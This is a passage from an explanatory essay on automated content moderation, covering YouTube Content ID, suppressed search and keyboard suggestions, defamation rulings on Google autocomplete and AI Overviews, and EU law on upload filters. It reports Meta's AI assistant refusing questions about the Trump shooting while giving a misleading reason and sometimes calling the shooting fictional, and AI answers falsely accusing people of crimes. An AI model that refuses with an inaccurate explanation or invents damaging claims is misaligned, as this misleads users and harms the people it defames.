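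Honest mistakes have the same effect. A news channel gave Content ID a broadcast that included free-to-use NASA footage of a Mars rover. Content ID then made claims against other channels that had shown the footage, including NASA's own. YouTube cites this case in its report for the first half of 2022 and concedes that one bad file can affect "hundreds or even thousands of videos". Classical music causes similar trouble. In 2018 a music professor named Kaiser opened a test account and uploaded recordings that were out of copyright in Germany. TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* reports that he quickly received claims on music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner.

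YouTube restricts access to Content ID for this reason, and its experience with the web form, which anyone can use, supports the policy. Its reviewers judged more than 6% of the form's removal requests in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership. The restriction also helps explain why independent labels get less protection, although smaller owners can still get their work into the database through a service provider. One creator in Kaye and Gray's study suggested exploiting this route by releasing your own song through a distributor and adding it to the end of a video that contained a Taylor Swift song, so that you and her record company would both claim the video and share the money.

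### Taking the money instead of the video

Copyright owners chose to earn money from over 90% of the claims in 2025. By the end of 2024, they had received more than $12 billion in advertising revenue through Content ID. A record label that earns money from a fan's wedding video has a reason to leave it online. Sag's *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) notes that automated enforcement may make platforms more hospitable to some kinds of user content but may also burden fair use.

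The 90% figure somewhat overstates the share of claimed videos that people can watch. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, a vertical video of one to three minutes is blocked while it has an active claim, even if the copyright owner chose to earn money from it. The remaining claims, under 10% of the total, could include as many as 250 million blocks or tracking claims a year.

Even so, most claims have a mild effect. If a label wrongly claims a holiday video that would never have earned money, the uploader loses nothing and viewers see an advertisement. Nathanson gets a claim on every review he makes and lets them all stand, because "all they're taking is the ad money". He would rather lose that money than spoil the reviews by editing them.

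Nathanson can afford this because his fans pay him directly through the membership site Patreon. For creators who depend on advertising, a wrongful claim takes part of their income. In another case, a claim put advertisements on a video by the film critic Lindsay Ellis after she had promised a sponsor that it would carry no other promotions. Grosse Ruse-Khan also objects in principle, arguing that if copyright law lets a critic use a clip for free, the clip's owner has no right to the critic's income. YouTube and the owner both profit from claims, so neither has much reason to look for wrongful ones.

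Complaints suggest that creators mind losing videos more than losing money. Of the 135 complaint videos that Hallinan and her colleagues studied, 106 dealt with strikes and only 34 with automated claims, although automated claims are far more common. In 2025, uploaders also contested 9.9% of removals made through the web form, about 19 times the dispute rate for Content ID claims. Part of that gap must come from the higher share of false requests on the form. A fairer test would compare disputes over blocked videos with disputes over videos that only lost advertising money, but the 2025 totals don't separate the two.

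Accuracy is also part of why people put up with Content ID. Most people who upload a hit song know they didn't write it, and they would be much less patient if the system regularly claimed videos that contained nobody else's work. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the audit found many errors and people still put up with the system every day. For casual uploaders, the main reason is probably that they lose so little from a claim. Professionals have more to lose, and seem to put up with the system largely because they fear strikes and have nowhere else to go. Ellis, who had over a million subscribers on YouTube, told the EFF, "Where am I supposed to go?" Hardly any of the creators in Hallinan's study proposed leaving the site.

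A case from October 2026 shows how much worse a wrongful removal can be. Samantha Shokin had recorded a 50-second version of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic (TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026)). A company that uploads large numbers of AI-generated videos to YouTube said it owned her recording. It used an automated tool to send a formal removal request rather than a Content ID claim, so YouTube removed the video and gave Shokin a strike. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), YouTube rejected both of her appeals, and the company dropped its claim within minutes of an email from a reporter. The company said the video had earned no money and received no views, although it had 125,000 views.

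YouTube has recently given uploaders outside the European Economic Area another way to clear a claim, by replacing the claimed song with an AI-generated instrumental (Rijo 2026, *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*). This will help someone who only wanted background music, but not a critic who is reviewing the song.

YouTube has also extended claims to people's likenesses, but these claims offer no money to share. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they appear in the same menu as copyright claims and block the video, but don't result in a strike. If uploaders tolerate copyright claims mainly because their videos stay online, they would probably dispute likeness claims far more often.

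## Suppressed search suggestions and keyboard corrections, 2010 to 2026

YouTube notifies uploaders when it blocks a video and lets them dispute the claim, but a user gets no message and has nothing to dispute when a search engine leaves out a suggestion or a phone fails to offer the right spelling. This silent suppression usually adds only a few keystrokes, because people can still type the whole search or word. But anyone who notices the omission has to guess the reason, and in an election year many people guess political bias.

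### How Google makes and removes suggestions

Google's autocomplete suggests searches as someone types. Google says its systems find common searches that match the letters typed so far, and also use the person's language, location and past searches, and what is currently popular. Other systems then try to block suggestions that are violent, sexually explicit, hateful, disparaging or dangerous, or that would lead to such material. If they miss one, Google's staff can remove it and close variations.

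Google has added to its published reasons for removing suggestions. An early account, Search Engine Land's *How Google Instant's Autocomplete Suggestions Work*, lists hate, violence, pornography, piracy, personal information and legal orders. The current policy also excludes suggestions that favour or oppose a politician, make claims about the integrity of an election, or pair a named person with a disparaging term. Google may make exceptions, for instance for suggestions with a historical or educational context.

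Adobe published nothing comparable when it put the banknote detector in Photoshop. Still, a general policy doesn't explain why a particular suggestion is missing. Google may have removed it, few people may have searched for it, or there may be a fault, and the list looks the same in each case.

### The words an iPhone would not correct

The Daily Beast's *The Apple 'Kill List'* (2013) describes a test of the iPhone's spelling menu. The phone underlined a misspelled word in red, and a double tap brought up suggested corrections. The journalists misspelled each of roughly 250,000 words in two ways and entered the misspellings automatically on a simulated iPhone with factory settings. About 20,000 words looked problematic, so they tried 12 more misspellings of each. They listed a word only if the phone did not suggest it for any of the 14 misspellings.

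The final list had more than 14,000 words, all of which the phone accepted when someone spelled them correctly. Most were technical or rare, such as "nephrotoxin" and "sempstress", but dozens were ordinary words, including "abortion", "rape", "murder" and "suicide". Someone who typed "abortiom" got no correction, although "m" is next to "n" on the keyboard and the phone could correct misspellings of nearly 150,000 other words.

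Fourteen attempts per word leave little doubt that the gaps were real, but the reason for them is harder to establish. Apple might have left out rarely used words to save storage, which would explain "nephrotoxin" but hardly "murder", since the phone did correct "abomasum" (a cow's fourth stomach) and "lycanthropy". The Daily Beast also found that older iPhone software had corrected "abortion" and "rape", but it did so through autocorrect, a separate feature that changes words as people type.

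Techlicious (2013) presumed that Apple didn't want phones to put offensive words into people's messages by accident. That reason fits autocorrect better than a menu from which the user has to pick the word, unless Apple used one list for both. Aaron Sheedy of Nuance, which makes keyboard software, told The Daily Beast that the industry calls such lists "kill lists", and that phones for mainland China have a special one. The best explanation is probably a deliberate list for the charged words and rarity for most of the others.

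Apple declined to comment. It had faced a similar suspicion in 2011, when its voice assistant, Siri, failed to find abortion clinics. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, said then that the omissions were not intentional. Jillian York of the EFF told The Daily Beast that the missing corrections weren't outright censorship but denied customers a choice. Techlicious raised a more serious problem, that victims of domestic violence may text for help when a phone call isn't safe and shouldn't have to struggle with the keyboard.

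Apple was better known for changing a common swear word to "duck", a mistake people saw in their own messages and joked about for years. Finding the missing corrections took a computer program. In June 2023 Apple announced that the next iPhone keyboard would learn the swear words its owner uses. NPR's *'What the duck' no more* (2023) quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, on people who "just want to type a ducking word". Users could thus override the correction by typing, without having to ask anyone. But the change concerned autocorrect, so the questions about the spelling menu remained.

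### Testing search engines for blocked words

The researcher Nicholas Diakopoulos ran a similar test of search suggestions and published the results in Slate's *Sex, Violence, and Autocomplete Algorithms* (2013). He entered 110 sex-related words into Google and Bing. If a word produced no suggestions, he took this as a sign that the company had blocked it, as he explains in the Tow Center's *Autocompletions on Google and Bing*.

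Google blocked more of the words than Bing did, but Diakopoulos attributed this to different methods. For "dick", Google showed nothing, while Bing showed only clean suggestions such as "dick's sporting goods". Bing also treated some sexual words as typing errors, for example by suggesting recipes for fingerling potatoes. Counting the words with no suggestions therefore understates how much Bing filtered. The count may also include a few slang terms that have no suggestions because hardly anybody searches for them.

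Bing offered no suggestions for "homosexual". A Microsoft spokesperson replied that harmless-looking searches can sometimes lead to adult content. Web filters made the same error when they blocked health sites, but library users at least saw a notice. Both search engines also blocked too little. They became stricter when Diakopoulos put "child" before a search term, but some suggestions still led towards child sexual abuse material.

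He then tried 348 violent verbs in questions beginning "How to" and "How can I". Many of the suggestions were about beating opponents in video games. Google blocked suggestions for "how to molest" but suggested searches for advice on poisoning a cat and dismembering a body. A filter that checks only a few words has little information about what the user means, since "how to beat" could begin a question about a video game or an assault.

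Google told Diakopoulos that a committee met periodically to review complaints and suggest changes. As with school web filters, most complaints were probably about underblocking, because few people notice when a harmless suggestion is missing. AlgorithmWatch's *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation* argues that, without an audit, nobody can say exactly how these features work or affect users.

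### The missing suggestions about Donald Trump

On 13 July 2024 a gunman shot at presidential candidate Donald Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Two weeks later, people who typed "attempted assassination of tr" into Google got a suggestion about Harry Truman but none about Trump. Typing "president donald" brought up "president donald duck" and "president donald regan". Elon Musk asked whether this was election interference. According to AP's *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024), posts by prominent people accusing Google of it received more than a million likes and shares.

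Google told Fortune (2024) that it had taken no "manual action" on the suggestions. Isakowitz (2024), a Google vice president, wrote to Senator Roger Marshall that Google's systems block suggestions about hypothetical violence against current political figures. An attempt to kill Trump was hypothetical before 13 July, and the systems, which were out of date, kept treating it that way afterwards. Truman's name could appear because the rule doesn't cover historical figures. The "president donald" problem was a separate bug, which also affected suggestions for Barack Obama and the search "vice president k".

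This explanation is plausible. VERIFY tried the same kind of search with Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, and Google offered no suggestions about assassination attempts on them either. In a PolitiFact fact-check, Cercone and Swann (2024) report that typing "President Ba" had brought up the suggestion "President Barbie" instead of Barack Obama. Complete searches about the shooting also returned plenty of results throughout.

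The control test couldn't show whether Google would have updated its filter faster for a Democrat, because nobody had just shot at Biden or Harris. Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University and Michael Ekstrand of Drexel University told AP that they saw nothing suspicious, but that proving bias from outside would be extremely difficult. Doing so would take far more than a few searches and could trigger Google's defences against automated data collection. These obstacles also make it hard for Google to show that it wasn't biased. Marshall (2024) had asked the company for employees' written correspondence about updating the search function, which might have settled the matter. Isakowitz's four-page reply mentions no such correspondence.

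People accused Google of bias over the missing suggestions even though most could have solved the problem by typing "ump". They objected to the possibility that someone had made a political decision and hidden it, and Google published its detailed explanation only after the accusation had spread. In a similar dispute in 2025, The Independent reported that Google's AI Mode, which normally writes an answer, gave only a list of links for a question about Trump's mental acuity but wrote a summary for the same question about Biden. Google replied that its systems automatically determine when an AI answer is useful and aren't always consistent.

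### An open refusal that drew the same charge

Meta had a similar problem to Google's that July, but its AI assistant refused openly. In a screenshot described by Cercone and Swann, someone asked Meta AI about the attempt on Trump's life. It declined to answer, adding that it didn't always have up-to-date information, and then gave a detailed answer about Harris's presidential campaign. Trump urged his supporters to "go after Meta and Google".

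Writing for Meta, Kaplan (2024) explained in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that the company had programmed the assistant to give a generic reply about the shooting because early reports were confused and it didn't want to risk giving false information. He conceded that Meta should have updated that instruction sooner. In a few cases the assistant did answer and wrongly described the shooting as fictional.

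An open refusal can still draw a charge of bias if the reason given is unconvincing. Harris announced her campaign eight days after the shooting, so a lack of recent information could not explain why Meta's assistant answered a question about her campaign but declined one about the shooting. The message "Meta has paused answers about this shooting because early reports conflict" would have been accurate and much harder to mistake for favouritism. Photoshop's message at least named banknotes and linked to the central banks' website, so customers who objected could argue about the actual rule.

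Search users seem to want more explanation too. For *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, Jhaver (2026) interviewed 20 regular search engine users. They broadly agreed that companies should remove clearly inappropriate suggestions, such as those leading to illegal content, and they expected more moderation from search engines than from social media. But they also wanted to know where suggestions came from, hear the outcome of their reports, and have their own blocking tools. All of them thought the existing reporting buttons were too hard to find. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but they suggest that people can accept filtering and still dislike its secrecy.

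Telling users that a suggestion has been withheld would sometimes defeat the purpose of withholding it. If Google announced that it had withheld a suggestion linking a named businessman to fraud, the notice would spread the accusation. But a message that suggestions are off for searches about political violence would harm nobody, and in July 2024 it might have spared Google much of the trouble. Withholding suggestions without notice is easier to defend for false claims about private individuals, which brought Google before the courts, than for whole subjects.

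### "Scientology" and "fraud"

In May 2010 the founder of a German company that sold food supplements and cosmetics, identified in court papers as R.S., typed his name into Google. Autocomplete suggested his name followed by "Scientology" and by "Betrug" (fraud). He said that he had no connection with Scientology, that nobody had investigated him for fraud, and that no search result linked him to either. He and the company obtained a temporary injunction, and the suggestions disappeared. They then sued for a permanent ban, legal costs and compensation.

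Two courts in Cologne dismissed the suit. The appeal court reasoned that a suggestion means only that other people have searched for those words or that the words appear somewhere online, which was true. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) overturned this ruling in May 2013. Its *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013) argues that users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name they typed, and that Google encourages this expectation by showing frequent combinations because they are likely to be useful. A reader would therefore understand that R.S. had something to do with Scientology or fraud. The judges had to assume at this stage that he didn't, which made this a false statement of fact that he did not have to tolerate.

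The court then treated the suggestions as Google's own content, because Google's program had analysed users' searches, combined the words and offered them to the public. It therefore denied Google the protection that German law gives internet companies by limiting their liability for material other people supply.

This didn't make Google liable for every harmful suggestion. Developing the software was a legitimate business, and a defamatory combination appeared only when enough users typed it. Google could be at fault for failing to take reasonable precautions. The judges thought that checking every suggestion in advance would make the feature impossible, or at least unreasonably difficult, to run. But they said a preventive filter might be necessary and practicable for material such as child sexual abuse images. In general, Google had to act only once it knew of a violation. After a complaint,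 it also had to prevent such violations in future. The court sent the case back to Cologne to apply this test.

Requiring Google to act once it is notified is far more practical than requiring it to check suggestions in advance, but it gives the company a reason to remove too much. When somebody complains, Google has to decide whether the suggestion is false, often with only the complainant's account. Removing the suggestion does the company almost no harm, while keeping it risks a lawsuit. Complaints can come from fraudsters as well as honest businessmen. People who might have wanted the suggestion never find out that it existed, so they can't contest its removal.

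DW's *No to autocomplete suggestions* (2013) reports that a Hamburg court had postponed another case until the ruling. Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, had sued because Google suggested "escort" and "prostitute" next to her name. She and Google later settled.

### Piracy in France, triads in Hong Kong

France's highest civil court ruled on piracy-related search suggestions on 12 July 2012. A record industry association wanted Google to stop suggesting words such as "torrent" and "Megaupload" when people searched for musicians. A lower court had refused, partly because the suggestions did not infringe copyright. The high court reversed that decision, holding that removing the suggestions would make pirated music harder to find and that a court could order such a measure even if it wouldn't be completely effective.

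This reasoning goes further than the German court's. R.S. objected to a false message about himself, but nobody in the French case claimed that suggesting "torrent" conveyed anything untrue about a singer. The harm was that the suggestion might lead people to unlawful downloads. Torrents are a way of sharing large files, and people also use them for lawful downloads, so a court that orders suppression on this ground has to accept some overblocking.

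In Hong Kong the businessman Albert Yeung, whose company manages celebrities, sued Google for linking his name with triads, the local criminal gangs. Cheung's *Defaming by Suggestion* compares his case with the German one. Google argued that it was a passive medium because no human took part in producing a suggestion. In August 2014 Justice Marlene Ng rejected this argument at an early stage and allowed the suit to continue. She found a good arguable case that Google was a publisher, because it built and ran a system that generated material as the company intended.

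The judge didn't finally decide whether Google was liable. Under Hong Kong's common law, inherited from England, the main publisher of a libel is strictly liable, but someone with a subordinate role, such as a newsagent, can escape liability by showing that he neither knew nor should have known about the libel. An English judge held in 2009 that Google wasn't a publisher of its search results at all. Cheung thinks these categories fit autocomplete badly, because Google is neither entirely active nor entirely passive. She favours liability once Google has received a substantial complaint, which is close to the German solution.

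### Who is responsible for an AI's answer?

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, wrongly connected two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps. The law firm SKW Schwarz notes that autocomplete already suggested "Betrugsmasche" (scam) after one company's name, and that choosing this suggestion brought up the overview. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the AI had confused the publishers with other, disreputable firms. None of the pages linked in the overview made the connection.

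On 28 May 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google over false claims in an AI overview. LG München I (2026) treats the overview as Google's own content, as the BGH had treated Google's search suggestions, and denies Google the protections for companies that host or find other people's material. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) quotes the court's reason that the AI rewrites results "in its own words and according to its own structure". Google replied that readers could check the links, but the court didn't accept that this was the readers' job.

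The Munich judges departed from the 2013 ruling on notice by holding Google directly liable, without limiting its responsibility to violations it knew about. PPC Land reports that the judges argued the victims could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false statements. They reasoned that if Google had to remove only obvious violations, someone defamed by a less obvious falsehood would have no adequate remedy. The law firm DAC Beachcroft adds that the judges thought Google could review the overviews and people could use the internet without them.

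The argument about websites is a weaker distinction than it appears, because R.S. had nobody else to sue either. By his account, no search result linked him to fraud. The BGH's practical objection to advance checking also seems to apply at least as strongly to whole paragraphs written on demand. A better reason to treat the cases differently is that the harmful suggestion about R.S. depended on what other users had typed, while the AI produced the false account of the publishers without that input. An overview that begins with "Yes" and then accuses a company is also much harder to read as a mere pointer than two words in a search box.

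Google has announced an appeal. The publishers had sent Google a formal warning first, so they might have won under the older rule too. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) discusses the decision alongside one that a Berlin court made days later. According to SKW Schwarz, the Berlin court took a different approach.

A court in Aachen then ruled for a doctor and banned false answers in Google's AI Mode. Searching the doctor's name with the German word for suspension from work had produced another professor's criminal conviction. Pfitzer (2026) recounts in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* that the doctor wrote to Google on the day he learned of the answer. Google declined to act, and did nothing after a lawyer's warning. In this case, at least, the duty to act on notice could have stopped the error within days if Google had taken the first complaint seriously.

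In the United States, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a suit over false statements by ChatGPT. In the suits against Google discussed here, judges have decided only that the cases may continue. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, who says Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she saw a "new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents at this stage.

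Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and says that the chatbot's own responses stated this. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses this theory as a way to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Adams declined to rule the theory out before the parties had exchanged evidence. The chatbot's account of its own programming may be unreliable, since it also invented crimes, but the dispute shows how an unexplained wrong answer, like an unexplained gap, encourages people to look for a political motive.

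Plaintiffs could have a better chance of proving that a company knew a claim was false if they had already told the company so. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, won permission in September 2026 to pursue part of his case over AI Overviews. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he alleges Google kept publishing false claims, including that he was serving a life sentence, long after he had told the company they were wrong.

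The German courts have carried over the idea that a company is responsible for words its own program composes, but they haven't settled whether it must prevent errors before anyone complains. The American judges haven't decided yet whether Google is liable. If companies lose more of these cases, they will probably suppress more. Google can comply with an injunction by showing no overview for a particular name, and since many searches produce no overview anyway, readers won't know that a court was involved. A chatbot has no list of links to show instead, as Techdirt points out. Its maker would have to choose between openly refusing to discuss the person and giving an answer that leaves something out without saying so.

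## European court limits on upload filters, 2011 to 2026

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has ruled three times on how much companies must check in advance for copyright infringement. In 2011 and 2012, it rejected demands that internet companies install filters. In 2022, it upheld a law that in practice makes large platforms use them, but only because the law also limits what the filters may block.

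### The Belgian music society's filters

In 2004 SABAM, which manages the rights of Belgian composers and music publishers, concluded that customers of the internet provider Scarlet were sharing its music through peer-to-peer programs. These programs send files directly between users' computers, so Scarlet only carried the traffic. SABAM asked a Brussels court to make Scarlet block the files. An expert appointed by the court found many technical obstacles to filtering but couldn't entirely rule out that it was feasible. In 2007 the court ordered Scarlet to stop the sharing or pay a recurring penalty. Scarlet appealed, and the appeal court asked the CJEU whether EU law allowed such an order.

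The CJEU's *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011) divides the filter's work into four steps. Scarlet would have to find the peer-to-peer traffic among all its customers' communications, find the files containing protected works, determine which ones people were sharing unlawfully, and block them. Software can find and block files, but whether the sharing is unlawful is a legal question. The answer can depend on copyright exceptions that differ between countries, whether the work is still in copyright, and whether its author made it available for free.

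The Court refused to allow the order. Scarlet would have had to watch everything its customers sent, and EU law forbids national authorities to impose such general monitoring. The company would also have had to pay for a complicated, permanent system that protected even works nobody had created yet. The filter would have collected internet addresses that identify customers. It also "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content", and so might block lawful communications. Unlike the American trial judges in the library case, the CJEU relied on the risk of such errors and cited no measured error rates.

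SABAM wanted a similar filter on Netlog, a social network, which did store what its members posted. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the CJEU found that the filter would have required Netlog to monitor almost all the data of all its users. Agence Europe's *Court confirms its opposition to internet data filtering* (2012) reports that the judges repeated their reasoning from the Scarlet case almost word for word.

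In both rulings, the Court rejected only a filter that covered every customer and all their communications, as a preventive measure, at the company's sole expense and with no time limit. It confirmed that national courts could order companies to prevent further infringements by other means. It had no reason to consider filters that companies chose to install, as YouTube had done in 2007.

### What Article 17 requires

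Under the older EU rules, a platform was generally not liable for a user's infringing upload if it didn't know about it and removed it promptly on finding out. Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive makes large content-sharing platforms directly liable for what their users upload. A platform therefore needs a licence from the copyright owner. If it has none, it can escape liability only by showing that it

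- made its best efforts to get a licence,
- made its best efforts to keep specific works off the platform, if their owners had supplied the necessary information, and
- promptly removed works after a proper notice from the owner, and made its best efforts to stop people from uploading them again.

A platform's lawyers can meet the first condition, but the other two require the platform to compare new uploads with a growing list of works, which only software can do on a service as large as YouTube. The European Commission's first proposal explicitly named content recognition technologies. After heavy criticism, lawmakers removed the phrase and expanded the article from three paragraphs to ten, but they kept the duty that made the technology necessary.

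Opponents called the article a law on "upload filters", and tens of thousands of people marched against it in German cities shortly before the vote. They feared that software would block parodies and quotations along with pirated films. The European Parliament adopted the directive anyway on 26 March 2019. According to *What happens next with upload filters in the EU* by EDRi, itself a critic of the law, the music industry celebrated the result as a victory for creators, although authors and civil society groups were worried.

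The longer text gave users several protections. Cooperation between platforms and copyright owners must not keep lawful uploads offline, and users in every member state must be able to rely on exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. The article also rules out general monitoring. Platforms must offer a fast complaint procedure with human review, and users must have access to an impartial body outside the platform and to the courts. On YouTube, by contrast, the claimant makes the first two decisions on a disputed claim.

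The rules apply only to services that organise and promote user uploads for profit and whose main purposes include giving the public access to large amounts of copyrighted material from those uploads. Non-profit encyclopedias, online marketplaces and private cloud storage are exempt. A platform less than three years old with annual turnover below €10 million has lighter duties, though it must prevent repeat uploads once it has more than five million visitors a month.

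### Poland's challenge

Poland sued in May 2019, asking the CJEU to strike out the duty to keep works off the platform and the duty to prevent repeat uploads or, failing that, the whole of Article 17. The judges decided they couldn't remove the two duties without changing the rest of the article, so they considered the article as a whole.

The Parliament and the member states' Council argued that the wording didn't require automatic filters. At the hearing in November 2020, neither they nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU therefore concluded that platforms must in effect review uploads before publication and, depending on the number and type of files they receive, must use automatic tools (paragraphs 53 and 54). The court found that such filtering is "liable to restrict an important means of disseminating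 online content" (paragraph 55).

The judges found that the restriction was "the direct consequence" of the liability rules (paragraph 56), rejecting the EU institutions' argument that any restriction was the platforms' doing. Lawmakers who threaten a company with liability can therefore be responsible for the filter it installs, even if they let the company choose the method.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows restrictions on free expression if they are set out in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and are proportionate. Poland proposed requiring platforms only to seek licences and, once notified, to remove works. The Court agreed that this would restrict expression less, but found that it would protect copyright less effectively (paragraph 83). The restriction could therefore stand if the safeguards were good enough, and the need for them is "all the greater where the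 interference stems from an automated process" (paragraph 67).

The most important safeguard is the ban on blocking lawful uploads. A platform need only make its "best efforts" against infringing uploads, but for lawful ones the article "prescribes a specific result to be achieved" (paragraph 78). Platforms therefore cannot use "measures which filter and block lawful content when uploading" (paragraph 85). The judges repeated their test from the SABAM cases, that a filter that might not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content "would be incompatible with the right to freedom of expression" (paragraph 86).

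The Court also limited what a platform has to work out for itself. Copyright owners must first supply the relevant information (paragraph 89). Even then, the platform does not have to block an upload if finding it unlawful "would require an independent assessment of the content" by the platform, in light of that information and any copyright exceptions (paragraph 90). A removal notice must contain enough information for the platform to see that the upload is illegal "without a detailed legal examination" (paragraph 91).

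Complaint procedures come only after these limits. The judges called them "additional" safeguards, for cases where platforms "nonetheless erroneously or unjustifiably block lawful content" (paragraph 93). France had argued, by contrast, that a complaint procedure was largely enough. The law firm Wiggin (2021) summarises the French position as saying that some temporary discomfort to free expression is tolerable because a platform can put wrongly blocked material back online. Poland had replied that a delayed upload might no longer interest anyone by the time it appeared.

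Poland lost, and Article 17 remained in force. But the Court's reasoning helped critics of filters considerably, because the article is valid only with the limits the Court described.

### Should filters stop only clear cases?

The judges didn't define an "adequate" filter. Taken literally, paragraph 78 forbids a platform to block even one lawful upload, a standard no filter could meet at YouTube's scale. In paragraph 93 the Court assumes that mistakes will still happen, so it must accept some of them, but it didn't set a permitted error rate.

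The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, had proposed a more specific rule in July. In his opinion (CJEU, *Poland v Parliament and Council*, 2021), he argued that platforms should block an upload in advance only if it manifestly infringes copyright, because it is identical or equivalent to the work that the owner identified. In doubtful cases, such as a short extract in a longer video, the upload should stay online during the dispute. He accepted that filters would make some mistakes, but thought platforms should not use one for a type of work where it would produce many false positives.

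The European Commission's guidance, issued the month before, took a similar position but made one large exception. Copyright owners could "earmark" works if unauthorised uploads might cause them significant economic harm, and platforms would then take special care with those works. If this meant blocking an upload that didn't manifestly infringe merely because the owner claimed such a risk, the Advocate General wrote, "I cannot agree with this" (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

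Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Article 17 survives, but freedom of expression safeguards are key* (2022) says that the Court avoided concrete guidance on both "manifestly infringing" and "earmarked" material but probably agreed with its adviser. This seems the better reading. If a platform needn't make its own legal assessment, it can be required to block only what a match and the owner's information show to be unlawful. That usually includes a full copy of a new film but not a 20-second clip in a review.

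There is a serious argument for blocking more than that, because delay hurts copyright owners too. A film leaked on its opening weekend or a live football match can lose much of its value within hours. A clip of a goal lasts only a few seconds, but it may be the part of the match that most people want to see. A rule that favours uploaders in doubtful cases makes owners bear the harm from delay instead, and some infringing uploads will get through.

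The French Ministry of Culture also defends recognition tools because they support licensing and let owners earn money from uploads. YouTube's figures support this, as owners there choose money over blocking in most cases. But a platform with no licence has no such revenue to share with them, and Article 17 requires it to keep their works offline.

### Germany's fifteen-second rule

Because a filter can't recognise a parody, Germany based its rule mainly on the amount of borrowed material, which a filter can measure. Its law on platforms' copyright liability, the *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz*, took effect in August 2021, about nine months before the Polish judgment. A platform that uses automated blocking must publish uploads that the law presumes lawful and keep them online until any complaint is decided.

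To qualify, an upload must combine less than half of another person's work (or all of it, if the work is a picture) with other material. It must also be either a minor use or flagged by the uploader as lawful. A minor use is limited to 15 seconds of film, video or audio, 160 characters of text, or 125 kilobytes for a picture. It must also be non-commercial or earn only insignificant income.

Suppose a student makes a one-minute parody of a two-hour film, using a 12-second clip from it and 48 seconds of her own acting, and earns nothing from the video. The film company has asked the platform to block its film, and the filter finds the clip. The clip is about 0.2% of the film and under the 15-second limit, and the student has added her own material. The platform has to publish the video, and neither its software nor its staff need to assess whether it is a parody or how good it is.

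If the clip lasts 25 seconds, the video no longer counts as a minor use. Before blocking it, the platform must tell the student about the film company's request and let her flag the clip as lawful. The video goes online if she flags it as a parody; otherwise, the platform can block it. If the film company makes its request after the video is online, the student gets 48 hours to add the flag.

The film company can then complain, and the platform has a week to decide. Until then the video normally stays up. A trusted copyright owner can have it taken down sooner if a person has checked the video and the owner declares that the use is unlawful and seriously harms its business. A platform must temporarily stop a user from flagging uploads after repeated false flags, and it must likewise exclude an owner who repeatedly makes wrongful blocking requests.

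The flag lets users override the filter themselves, whereas American library users had to ask someone. The student only has to state that her use is lawful, and it is then up to the film company to object. This should help people who would never have filed a complaint, but only if they know the law well enough to use the flag or are confident enough to guess.

Length is still a crude test of whether a use is lawful. A ten-second clip can infringe copyright, and a parody of a 30-second advertisement may need more than half of it, which would put the parody outside the presumption even if a court later found it lawful. The German rule determines what happens during a dispute and does not decide who is right.

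### Whom the rulings bind

All three judgments interpret EU law, so authorities and courts throughout the EU must follow them. National courts must also interpret their own copyright laws in line with the Polish judgment (paragraph 99). Article 17 applies to platforms through the national laws that implement it.

The Court ruled only on the directive and expressly left open whether any particular national law or platform's filter meets the standard (paragraph 71). The judgment therefore doesn't settle whether the German rule or YouTube's Content ID is acceptable. Article 17 doesn't cover an AI assistant that declines to answer one person's question, because the assistant isn't giving the public access to a large collection of its users' uploads.

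### The position by late 2026

Most member states added little to the directive's general rule that platforms must not block lawful uploads. In *The Post-DSM Copyright Report*, Nobre (2026) compared the laws of all 27 countries for COMMUNIA, a group that campaigns for users' rights in copyright. She found that five countries (Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany and Sweden) had specific safeguards against overblocking, 19 had only the general rule, and Italy, Lithuania and Spain had neither. Some of the five, including Germany, use fixed thresholds or user flags, while others rely on how likely an infringement is or how closely the upload matches the protected work.

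Countries also differ in what happens after a wrongful block. Nobre found that users or their organisations can take collective action over repeated blocking in Germany, Hungary and Sweden. Only Germany, Finland and Lithuania penalise copyright owners who abuse the system. Lithuania therefore offers some protection after a wrongful block, though it has no rule to prevent overblocking in advance. Three countries still lacked a complete exception for caricature, parody and pastiche, which the directive made mandatory.

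Nobre worked partly from machine translations and didn't systematically check her findings with national experts, so some of her classifications may be wrong. Her comparison covers only what the laws require, not what platforms do. A platform may use the same filter settings in Germany and Spain, or block more parodies in the country with the better law. To find out, researchers would need to upload the same test videos in several countries.

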